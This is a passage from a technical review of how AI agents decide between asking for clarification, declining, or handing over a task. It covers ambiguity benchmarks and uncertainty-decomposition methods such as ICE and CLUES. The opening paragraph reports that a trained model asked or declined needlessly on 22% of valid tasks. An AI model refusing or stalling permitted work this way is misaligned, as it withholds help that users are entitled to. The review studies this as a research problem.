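Training reduced the confusion but led to more needless questions and refusals. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on pairs of good and bad responses to similar questions. Before training, 54% of the model's questions came on tasks it couldn't do. Afterwards, 23% did, and the model correctly said it couldn't answer on 850 of these tasks, up from 218. But on tasks with nothing wrong, it asked or declined in 22% of cases, up from 2%.

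*Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the paper on an earlier benchmark called Noisy ToolBench, gives an idea of how common each kind of problem is. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 online tools. Of the requests with a problem, 56.0% lacked a necessary detail, 11.3% could refer to more than one thing, 17.3% contained an error such as a mistyped password, and 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do. The volunteers had descriptions of the tools, which ordinary users usually don't, so ordinary users probably ask for impossible things more often.

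Wang and colleagues then introduced the same four faults into 200 working requests. The agent should ask about the first three faults and decline requests with the fourth. The researchers measured whether the agent asked the expected question, called the right tools and gave a correct final answer, and how many of its questions and steps were redundant. None of these metrics counts how often an agent asked when it should have declined, so they can't be used to build a table like the one for Qwen.

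### Requests that nobody could carry out

Some requests fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps. Some come from 34 scenarios, each with three versions, in which the request is underspecified, infeasible, or needs the user's approval partway through. The other 210 tasks combine two or three of these problems. In one infeasible task, the user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. No agent could do this, but the user can fix it by giving the right address. If requests are grouped by whether the user can fix them this way, many "infeasible" ones belong with the unclear ones.

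AppWorld-UL allows a fairer comparison between types than CAR-bench does, because its versions come from the same scenarios and all require the agent to finish the job. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 62% of the infeasible tasks, 61% of those needing approval, 50% of the underspecified ones and 36% of those that combined several problems. Underspecified requests were also the hardest of the three single types for the Qwen, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models. An infeasible request often produces an error message, as the nonexistent address does, while an agent that attaches the wrong one of two notes may see no sign of a problem.

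The benchmark doesn't deduct points for extra questions, because Chen and colleagues didn't want to punish reasonable questions they hadn't anticipated. An agent could therefore gain by asking a lot, but in practice asking more didn't reliably raise scores. The researchers found that agents sometimes asked too vaguely to get a useful answer, or got one and then forgot an earlier part of the request.

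A customer service agent has to tell the two causes apart during the conversation because they call for different procedures. In *ReIn* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026), a second model reads the conversation at the start of each turn and looks for ambiguous and unsupported requests. A request is ambiguous if it uses a word like "that" with no clear referent, allows several readings or contradicts itself. It is unsupported if it calls for an action, option or subject area that the service doesn't cover. When the second model finds either problem, it inserts a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. If the request is ambiguous, the agent files an internal report on what was unclear and which actions it put off. If the request is unsupported, the agent transfers the user to a human.

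The test set has 588 conversations, half of each kind, adapted from an existing benchmark about airlines and shops. The researchers left contradictions and subject areas the agent doesn't cover out of the second model's instructions to see whether it would still choose the right plan. ReIn raised task success substantially, including on those unfamiliar types. Task success alone doesn't show how often the second model mistook one kind of trouble for the other. Such a mistake could send someone to a human agent when a short question might have been enough.

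### Robots that ask for help

CLARA, a robotics system from 2023, sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. It first estimates how uncertain a language model is about what the robot should do. If the uncertainty is high, it has the model judge whether the command is ambiguous or beyond the robot's abilities, and it asks a question only if the command is ambiguous. This order is a weakness, because when the model confidently plans something the robot can't do, CLARA never checks whether the command is feasible.

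KnowNo, also from 2023, doesn't try to separate the causes. A language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each one a probability. KnowNo keeps every option $y$ whose probability, given the command and scene $x$, reaches a threshold $t$:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge t\,\}$$

The robot carries out the remaining option if there is exactly one, and asks a person to choose if there are more. The researchers set the threshold using example commands for which they know the right step, so that the right step would have met the threshold in a chosen share of the examples, say 85%. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the right step will be among the remaining options at about that rate on new commands, if those commands resemble the examples.

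Suppose a robot can see a blue mug and a white mug, and the threshold is 0.25. A good planner told to "put the mug in the dishwasher" might give the two mugs probabilities of 0.48 and 0.46. Both pass the threshold, so the robot asks. The same planner told to put the *blue* mug in the dishwasher might give 0.95 and 0.02, so the robot acts. A weak planner that often mixes up objects might give 0.55 and 0.35 even for the blue mug, so the robot asks about a clear command.

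A weak planner also lowers the threshold, because it often gives the right step a low probability. To include that step in 85% of the examples, the researchers might have to set $t$ at 0.05. The robot would then ask even when the planner gave the blue mug 0.90 and the white one 0.06. The guarantee holds however good the planner is, but a robot with a worse planner asks more questions to meet it.

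The number of options therefore can't show whether the command was vague or the planner was weak, but the options themselves can help. If the robot offers both mugs after a command that didn't specify a colour, the command was vague. If it offers the white mug after the user has said "blue", the planner is at fault, and the user who answers is doing part of the planner's work.

Another way to separate the causes is to give the robot a vague and a clear version of the same command. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of written kitchen tasks, contains such pairs. Language models generated the tasks and people checked them. The labelling instructions describe a first set of 250 pairs and a plan for 750 more. A task counts as unambiguous if a person with ordinary knowledge could do it in the given kitchen without asking anything. Each clear task also has a second version that names objects loosely,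 such as asking for a "spacious mixing bowl" when the bowl has a different name in the kitchen's object list.

These versions could help sort KnowNo's questions by cause. If a robot asks about the clear version, the planner is weak. If it asks only when objects are named loosely, it has trouble matching words to objects, which is also a lack of skill. If it asks only about the ambiguous version, it is responding to the missing information.

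### Lack of skill comes in degrees

Most of these benchmarks represent inability with a missing tool. This is easy to label because the tool is either on the agent's list or it isn't, and the label is the same for every agent. A program can even do part of the checking, as in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), another entry in the CAR-bench challenge, which moves the decisive checks on an agent's actions from the model to ordinary code. But a list of tools doesn't show whether an agent can use them well. The dermatitis agent, for example, may have a working database connection and still link the database's tables correctly only six times in ten.

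Existing benchmarks contain many failures of this kind but give agents no credit for anticipating them. GPT-5 failed 24% of its attempts at CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, and those attempts would still have counted as failures if it had warned the driver that it might not manage and offered to hand over the task. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5 failed 22% of the tasks even when Chen and colleagues gave it all the user's answers at the start. The tasks it failed were unclear as originally written and also too hard for the agent on that run, but the labels record only that they were unclear.

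Fully specified tasks of increasing difficulty would test lack of skill directly. But researchers would have to run each agent many times on each task to measure how often it succeeds, then repeat this for every new model. That may be one reason such tests are rare. Even then, no success rate would mark the point at which an agent becomes "unable", because whether it should hand over a task also depends on the stakes and on how well the person would do it.

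## What a single uncertainty score cannot tell

Many systems decide whether to defer by comparing a score of the model's uncertainty with a threshold. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simulated household tasks in which a small model picks each action, but a larger model takes over whenever the small model's uncertainty is too high. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a question-answering system that initially decides to ask for clarification if the entropy of the model's sampled answers is above 0.45. High uncertainty therefore leads to a handover in one system and a clarifying question in the other. *CLAIM* notes that some questions produce varied answers but are still answerable, while others lack essential details but produce consistent answers, so it adds a separate check of whether the question is complete.

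### Types of uncertainty score

The scores that take the least compute use token probabilities. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Sterling" and "Holloway" are one token each and the model assigns them 0.6 and 0.9, the answer "Sterling Holloway" has a probability of 0.54. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so some scores use an average per token instead.

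Other scores measure agreement among samples. The system asks the model the same question several times and checks how similar the answers are, for instance by counting their distinct meanings. Semantic entropy is a widely used score of this kind. A second model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. The simplest version, which *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses, treats each cluster's share of the samples as its probability and computes the entropy. If seven of ten answers name Holloway and three name Johansson, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. Some versions also weight each answer by its token probabilities.

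For stated confidence, the model gets the question and its own answer and has to write down the probability that the answer is right.

These scores often disagree about which answers are doubtful. Using one Qwen model, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each score. Only about 15% of the questions on the semantic entropy list were also on the list for a score based on whether the model judged its own answer to be true. They argue that most of these scores measure how consistent a model is, not whether it is correct. That would explain why semantic entropy failed on the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Token probabilities might catch some of these errors, because a model can repeat an answer while giving it a low probability.

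### The identification problem

Suppose the dermatitis agent answers its question many times, reporting 4,000 patients half the time and 1,500 the other half. The request may not have said which age to use, and the agent may have correctly found that 4,000 patients are over 18 today and 1,500 were over 18 at diagnosis. Or the request may have specified age today, but the agent can't work out which diagnosis codes to include. The two totals then come from different lists of codes, and only one total is right.

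In both cases the answers are split 50/50, so the semantic entropy is 1 bit. More samples would only measure the split more precisely. In the first case, the user can resolve it by saying which age they meant. In the second, the agent needs help from someone who knows the codes. A person reading the two requests might see the difference, but a score computed only from the answers can't reflect it.

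Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, put this problem in mathematical form. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with the true distribution, $p^*$:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The left side, the cross-entropy, is the total uncertainty. The entropy of the true distribution, $H(p^*)$, is the aleatoric part. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic part. It equals $\sum_i p^*_i \log_2 (p^*_i/p_i)$, which is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they diverge.

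If both totals are right and equally likely to be what the user wants, $p^*$ is 50/50. The aleatoric part is then 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. If only one total is right, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1 bit. In both cases $p$ is the same and the two parts sum to 1 bit.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every possible $p$. For any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, the epistemic part is zero if the true distribution matches $p$. But if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, the model gives it a probability of at most $1/K$, so the epistemic part is at least $\log_2 K$ bits. Since $p$ is the same in both cases, no formula that uses only $p$ can distinguish them.

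Their paper studies "ambiguity" in questions such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, where several answers are right however clearly the user asks. This isn't quite the kind of ambiguity that a clarifying question resolves, but the proof doesn't depend on why the true answers are spread out, so it also covers unclear requests if $p^*$ represents how often users mean each reading. The proof doesn't cover methods that collect more information, for example by rewording the request or asking the model for pairs of answers.

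### When entropy measures knowledge

Semantic entropy and similar scores have done well in many published tests. Tomov and colleagues explain this by the fact that most of those tests use questions with one right answer. For such questions, the epistemic part is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and entropy limits how high that probability can be. With two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.88 bits, neither answer can have a probability above 0.7, so the epistemic part is at least 0.51 bits.

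Low entropy is less conclusive. A model that splits its answers 95/5 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.07 bits if the favoured answer is right and 4.3 bits if it is wrong. But a model that is accurate on average can't make many errors of that size, so low entropy usually means that its favoured answer is right.

Neither argument works if several answers are right. A model that has learned all of them should have high entropy, and a model with low entropy may have learned only one. Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because the standard formula counts disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two answers are right and equally likely, and half the models always give one while half always give the other. The average of their predictions is then exactly correct, so the true epistemic uncertainty is zero, even though the models disagree.

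To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They built two sets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553, and estimated each distribution from how often English Wikipedia mentions the relevant facts. For example, a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle has three right answers. They counted 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

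They then measured how often semantic entropy put two questions in the right order, with the higher score for the one where the model's epistemic uncertainty was larger. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. These are the results for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with TriviaQA as the set of questions that have one answer:

| Model size (parameters) | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
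| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

As the models get larger, semantic entropy becomes more useful on TriviaQA and almost useless on MAQA*. The researchers argue that small models often don't know any right answer and guess, so varied answers still indicate ignorance, while a larger model may vary its answers because it knows several right ones. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, high semantic entropy even tended to coincide with low epistemic uncertainty.

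The weak point is treating Wikipedia counts as the truth. According to the counts, a model asked to name a princess in *Frozen* should say "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33%. A model that always said "Elsa" would never be wrong, but this measure would give it an epistemic uncertainty of about 1.3 bits, more than that of a model guessing evenly between a right and a wrong answer. This matters because models trained to follow instructions gave a single answer to most of the questions. Counts from two other text collections produced similar distributions, which supports the counting method but not the assumption that a knowledgeable model should match the counts. The exact scores in the table depend on that assumption, though the proof doesn't.

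### The same question in three forms

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids the need for a true distribution by comparing three versions of the same question. One has a single right answer, another accepts any of several right answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. For instance, a clear question might ask which football club was first to win three named European tournaments, while the unclear version refers only to "those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and graduate students checked and often rewrote them, keeping 539 sets of three. The researchers then tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, the strongest of which was GPT-4.1.

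They measured each score by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard the model's answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the accuracy of those that remain. They then compare the area under this accuracy curve with the areas for discarding at random and for discarding every wrong answer first:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

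A PRR of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose there are two right and two wrong answers, and a score ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. After zero, one, two and three rejections, the accuracy is 50%, 67%, 50% and 100%, an average of 67%. A perfect ranking would average 79% and a random one 50%, so the PRR is about 0.57. (The researchers stop after discarding 75% of the answers.)

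The table shows averages over the five models. Only a request for clarification counts as a correct response to an unclear question, so a good uncertainty score should be high whenever the model answers such a question directly.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
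| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 scores did best when every question had one right answer. When a question has several, a model looks more uncertain than it should. If a model knows ten equally good answers and gives each a probability of 0.1, every answer it gives will be right but have a low probability, and its answers will seldom agree when it is asked the same question again.

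When a question was unclear, the models usually settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than when they got a clear question wrong. This makes the identification problem worse in practice. In the dermatitis example, the 50/50 split at least shows that something is wrong, but an agent that always assumes "over 18" means age today will give the same total every time, so its uncertainty score will be low.

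Uncertainty was still usually higher on unclear questions than on clear questions that the models answered correctly. For Gemma 3 12B, the published figures imply that semantic entropy is higher for an unclear question than for a correctly answered clear one about 71% of the time. For a wrongly answered clear question, the figure is 80%. A threshold would therefore catch some unclear questions, but a smaller share of them than of the wrong answers.

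The fall in PRR also overstates how much worse the scores became. Adding the unclear questions raised the share of incorrect responses from 23% to about 61%, and PRR can change with that share even if a score ranks answers equally well. AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, fell only from 0.79 to 0.74 on average for semantic entropy.

Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. But the prompt told them to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages questions. A different prompt could have produced more clarification requests, and perhaps different scores.

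The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using five scores that don't need token probabilities. All five again performed worse once unclear questions were added. For GPT-5.4, the performance of stated confidence fell least, from 0.625 to 0.577, while that of a score based on similarity among the model's answers fell from 0.729 to 0.445. Newer models may be better at expressing doubt about an unclear question than at varying their answers to it, but two models are too few to be sure.

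### Adding information about ambiguity

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) also found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions. When Qwen3-14B answered questions from AmbigQA, semantic entropy had a PRR of 0.54 on the unambiguous ones and 0.30 on the ambiguous ones. They counted an answer as right if it fit any accepted reading, so their finding supports the results from the matched questions under a more lenient definition of success.

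They also tested whether six uncertainty scores can detect ambiguity directly. With Llama 3.1 8B, every score had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.55 for telling ambiguous AmbigQA questions from unambiguous ones. This is barely above chance, so a high score is almost no evidence that a question is ambiguous.

Next, they trained a separate model to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous, and used its estimate to adjust the prediction of errors. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 and 21. Semantic entropy alone gave a 74% chance of an error. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered that to near zero, and the model's answer was acceptable.

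For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the adjustment raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513, while human labels of ambiguity raised it only to 0.471. The researchers suggest that a probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label, but the ambiguity estimate may also have added other information about likely errors. With all six uncertainty scores combined, the estimate raised PRR only from 0.555 to 0.571, and the human labels to 0.575. Knowing whether a question is ambiguous seems to help, but only a little if the system already uses several scores. The researchers chose the best settings on the same questions they used to report these results, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

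### What a threshold can do

A threshold on uncertainty can still catch some errors. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps by their household agent, which runs on a small model. The entropy of the small model's token predictions for its chosen action separated bad steps from good ones with an AUROC of 0.71. With Qwen3-80B as the small model, the agent completed 68% of tasks alone and 81% when it passed its most uncertain steps to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78%, so handing over about 15% of the decisions was enough to match it.

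But passing steps to GPT-5.2 at random raised the success rate to 77%. Much of the gain therefore came from using a stronger model some of the time, and the margins of error are wide enough to leave doubt about whether choosing uncertain steps works better than choosing at random. The system can also defer only to the larger model. If a user asks the agent to put a book away without saying where, the larger model lacks that information too.

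A system that can either ask the user for clarification or hand a request to an expert must distinguish unclear requests from those beyond its ability. Suppose the dermatitis agent's score passes the threshold on 100 requests, of which 60 are unclear and 40 are beyond its ability. If it always asks, 40 of its questions won't help, and if it always hands over, an expert gets 60 requests that still lack a detail. Raising the threshold would probably leave a larger share of requests that the agent can't handle, since wrong answers tend to score higher than unclear questions. But the agent would also answer more unclear requests without anyone noticing that they were unclear.

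A single score can point to the cause of uncertainty if the system has already ruled out the other causes. If epidemiologists had to make requests through a form that defined every term, and each request had one correct total, widely varying answers would suggest that the agent lacked the skill. For ordinary requests, the system needs evidence about the request itself. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how many ways a request can be read, without having the model answer it.

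## Separating the two causes by generating interpretations

A system can look for the cause of its uncertainty by writing out several readings of a request, answering each one several times, and comparing the answers. For the dermatitis question, it might run ten counts of the patients who are over 18 today and ten of those who were over 18 at diagnosis. If the totals differ between the readings but agree within each one, the request is unclear. If they vary within a single reading, the agent is having trouble with the task. Sampling answers to the original question can't distinguish these causes, partly because of the identification problem and partly because, as *Why Don't You Know?* found, models tend to settle on one reading and answer it confidently.

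### Input clarification ensembling

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, introduced the approach and gave it a formula. (An early version of the paper appeared in 2023.) In input clarification ensembling, or ICE, one model writes clarified versions of the request, and the same model or another answers each version ten times. The system merges answers that mean the same thing and splits their total entropy in two:

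$$H\big(q(Y\mid X)\big) = I(Y;C\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{q(C\mid X)}\big[H\big(q(Y\mid X\oplus C)\big)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the request, $C$ is a clarification, $Y$ is the answer, and $X \oplus C$ is the request with the clarification attached. The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled. The mutual information $I(Y;C\mid X)$ measures how much knowing the clarification narrows down the answer, and Hou and colleagues use it to measure ambiguity. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the clarification is known, which they treat as the model's own uncertainty.

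ICE uses the same formula that splits entropy between versions of a model, but it replaces the versions with readings and swaps the labels, so disagreement points to ambiguity instead of a gap in knowledge. ICE therefore needs only one model to answer the questions, and no access to its internals.

Suppose the dermatitis question has two equally likely readings and the agent always reports either 4,000 or 1,500 patients. The table shows three ways it might behave, with entropies in bits.

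| Answers for "over 18 today" | Answers for "over 18 at diagnosis" | Total | Ambiguity | Model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4,000 | Always 1,500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 4,000, half 1,500 | Half 4,000, half 1,500 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% 4,000, 10% 1,500 | 10% 4,000, 90% 1,500 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The pooled answers are half 4,000 and half 1,500 in every row, so the total entropy is always 1 bit and only its division between the two causes differs. In the top row, the agent needs only to know which age the user means. In the middle row, spelling out the age makes no difference, so a clarifying question about it wouldn't help. In the bottom row, the agent gives the total that doesn't match the reading one time in ten. That 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for ambiguity.

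Both parts can also be large at once. Suppose a model always names the right actor for the snake in the 2016 *Jungle Book* but picks one of four wrong names at random for the 1967 film. The total is then 2 bits, 1 from ambiguity and 1 from the model's own uncertainty. The model should ask which film the user means and warn that it may not know the answer.

Hou and colleagues caution that the last term measures a lack of knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole reason a request has several right answers. A model that can name all three components of the fire triangle will vary its answer when asked for one, and ICE would count that variation as a lack of knowledge. The term can also be too low, because it misses consistent errors, such as using the same wrong list of diagnosis codes every time.

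The formula also needs the same number of answers for each reading, because otherwise the ambiguity part can be negative. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026), which reuses the formula, points out that equal numbers prevent this. Suppose one reading has 18 answers, all 4,000, and another has two, one 4,000 and one 1,500. The pooled entropy is 0.29 bits and the average entropy within the readings is 0.5 bits, which leaves −0.21 bits for ambiguity.

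Hou and colleagues tested the ambiguity part against human labels for 200 AmbigQA questions. GPT-4 wrote the readings and GPT-3.5 answered them. The score separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for both semantic entropy and asking the model how confident it was that the question was ambiguous. They also built AmbigInst, a set of instructions with deliberate gaps, such as telling the model to sort some words without saying whether alphabetically or by length. On these instructions, ICE reached an AUROC of 0.81 and semantic entropy reached 0.66.

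Replacing the generated readings with the ones supplied in the datasets raised the AUROC to 0.90 on AmbigQA and 0.97 on AmbigInst. This suggests that finding the right readings is the hardest part. But AmbigQA supplies alternative readings only for questions that annotators labelled ambiguous, so using them probably revealed part of the label.

### Simulating the user's intent

INTENT-SIM, the method from Zhang and Choi, measures ambiguity without answering the request. A model writes one clarifying question, then answers it ten times as if it were the user. A second model puts two replies in the same group if either implies the other, and the score is the entropy of the groups. In their example, "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model asked whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% meant awards won and 20% nominations, which gives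 a score of 0.72 bits.

Because the method relies on a single clarifying question, it can miss other gaps. The dermatitis question leaves open which age the user means and whether to count from the first diagnosis or any diagnosis. If the model asks only about age, the simulated users may never mention the other gap.

Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on trivia questions, English-to-French translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, in six combinations of model and task. They checked whether its score predicted which outputs would improve if the model got a clarification. This is harder than predicting whether a request is labeled ambiguous, because a clarification helps only if the request is unclear and the model can do the task once it is clear. In translation, clarifications raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 86% but lowered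 that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 50% to 43%. Zhang and Choi attribute Llama's results to weak translation skills.

INTENT-SIM had the best AUROC in four of the six combinations, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 to 0.63. That isn't surprising, since it estimates whether the request is unclear, not whether the model could use the answer. The practical gains were also small. When GPT-3 could ask about only 10% of the trivia questions, choosing them by INTENT-SIM gave 17% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Choosing by the entropy of the model's ordinary answers gave the same improvement, and choosing at random would have given 10%.

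### Measuring degrees of similarity

ICE treats two answers as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that this is too coarse, since "extremely high" is closer in meaning to "somewhat high" than to "moderate". Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, uses the same readings and repeated answers but scores the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1. It then computes the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics that works on a matrix of similarities instead of a list of probabilities.

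For a matrix $K$ of similarities between $n$ answers, the von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues of $K/n$. For two equally common answers with similarity $s$, these eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$, and any others are zero. Unrelated answers ($s=0$) give 1 bit, identical answers ($s=1$) give 0, and a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.47. As in ICE, the ambiguity part is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy within each reading.

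Walha and colleagues compared the method with ICE on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, using GPT-4o to write the readings for both. These are the AUROCs for telling ambiguous requests from unambiguous ones:

| Model answering | AmbigQA, ICE | AmbigQA, Spectral | AmbigInst, ICE | AmbigInst, Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
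| Qwen3 235B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Spectral Uncertainty was clearly better on the artificial instructions but often made little difference on the trivia questions. On AmbigQA, it also needed an average of 57 answers per question and took 32 seconds with Phi-4, compared with 4 seconds for ordinary semantic entropy and 140 for ICE.

The result depends on how the method measures similarity. Walha and colleagues used a general-purpose model of sentence meaning, which rated the answers in AmbigInst as very similar because many were the same words in a different order. They had to make the measure 100 times as sensitive to small differences on that dataset. A database agent could have the same problem, because such a model rates "4,000 patients" and "1,500 patients" as similar even though the difference matters to the user.

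### How CLUES works

CLUES, the method that Ziletti and D'Ambrosi designed for questions about medical records, also uses graded similarities, but it compares the readings with each other as well as the answers. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes several readings of the question. It looks for gaps that are common in epidemiology, such as whether to count patients or records.
2. For each reading, the agent writes three database queries, runs them and puts each result into a sentence.
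3. Another model scores how similar the readings are to each other and how similar the answers are to each other. Two readings are similar if they would lead to logically equivalent queries.
4. CLUES computes the entropy of the readings, $H_I$, as the ambiguity score.
5. It removes the part of the similarity between answers that the readings explain, and computes the entropy of what remains, $H_{R\mid I}$, as the instability score.

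The similarities form one large matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} W_{II} & W_{IR} \\ W_{RI} & W_{RR} \end{pmatrix}$$

$W_{II}$ contains the similarities between readings, and $W_{RR}$ contains those between answers. Each entry of $W_{IR}$ is 1 if the answer came from that reading and 0 otherwise, and $W_{RI}$ is the transpose of $W_{IR}$.

To get an entropy from such a matrix, CLUES treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network:

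$$K = e^{-\tau L}, \qquad \rho = \frac{K}{\operatorname{Tr} K}, \qquad H = -\operatorname{Tr}(\rho \log \rho)$$

$L$ is the network's Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of each item's total link strength minus the matrix of individual link strengths. The constant $\tau$, set to 10, controls how readily similar items merge. The entropy is near zero if strong links connect all the items and highest if there are no links.

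It might seem that subtracting the ambiguity score from the entropy of the whole network would give the instability. But CLUES computes these entropies from networks of different sizes, so the usual rule for subtracting them doesn't apply. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tried it, they got impossible negative values in 37% to 60% of cases. They used the Schur complement instead:

$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,(W_{II} + \epsilon I)^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

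The subtracted part estimates how similar the answers should be, given how similar their readings are. The constant $\epsilon = 0.001$ ensures that the inverse exists. CLUES sets any negative eigenvalues of $S$ to zero and computes the entropy of the result.

The published formulas don't always behave as this explanation suggests. Suppose a request has two unrelated readings, and the agent gives two answers for each that agree with each other but are unrelated to the answers for the other reading. The request is ambiguous and the agent is stable, so the instability score should be zero. The readings explain all the similarity between answers, so $S$ is almost zero everywhere. But a network with almost no links has high entropy, so the formulas give a score of nearly 2 bits, the maximum for four answers. The released code may handle this case differently, and in the published experiments the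 instability score tended to be higher for wrong answers. Still, the example is a reason to check directly whether the score measures instability.

### What the CLUES experiments found

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi first tested CLUES on 300 questions from AmbigQA and 300 from SituatedQA, a dataset whose answers depend on time or place, using the readings supplied with the datasets. An answer counted as correct only if it fit the reading that had produced it, and a question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of its answers were correct. The table shows the AUROC for predicting failure with the instability score and with the entropy of the answers alone.

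| Model | AmbigQA, answers alone | AmbigQA, CLUES | SituatedQA, answers alone | SituatedQA, CLUES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.641 | 0.702 | 0.660 | 0.758 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.502 | 0.495 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.538 | 0.659 | 0.584 | 0.685 |
| All five, pooled | 0.550 | 0.627 | 0.567 | 0.641 |

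CLUES did better overall but was close to chance for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both datasets and for Qwen3 on AmbigQA. The comparison also favoured CLUES because every question had at least two readings, usually with different answers. A model generally had to vary its answers to succeed, so a score that treats all variation as a bad sign was bound to do poorly.

The gain was larger on 109 epidemiology questions, which five models answered at four levels of randomness. The pooled AUROC was 0.762 for CLUES and 0.600 for the answers alone. Again, the readings existed in advance, and Ziletti and D'Ambrosi had written one of them from the correct database query.

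A deployed system doesn't have that help. In the last experiment, CLUES generated the readings itself, and Ziletti and D'Ambrosi judged one final answer per question. The instability score no longer had an advantage. Its AUROC was 0.648, compared with 0.687 for the entropy of the answers alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

CLUES can still be useful if it sends each query to the right kind of help. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi divided the 2,180 answers from this experiment into four groups, or regimes, using the median of each score as the boundary between low and high:

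| Ambiguity | Instability | Recommended response | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 1.5% |
| High | Low | Ask for clarification | 3.3% |
| Low | High | Have a person review the output | 3.8% |
| High | High | Do both | 8.9% |

The group with high ambiguity and high instability contained 51% of the errors but only 25% of the queries. Reviewing it would catch twice as many errors as reviewing a random quarter, although 91% of the reviewed answers would be correct. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi don't report how many errors were in the quarter of queries with the highest answer entropy, so it isn't clear that selecting queries with CLUES works better than using that single score.

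The error rates also don't show that the recommended responses are right, because nobody clarified the queries in the ambiguous group to see whether that fixed the errors. Because the boundary is the median, about half of the queries will always count as ambiguous, even in a department where everyone writes clear requests.

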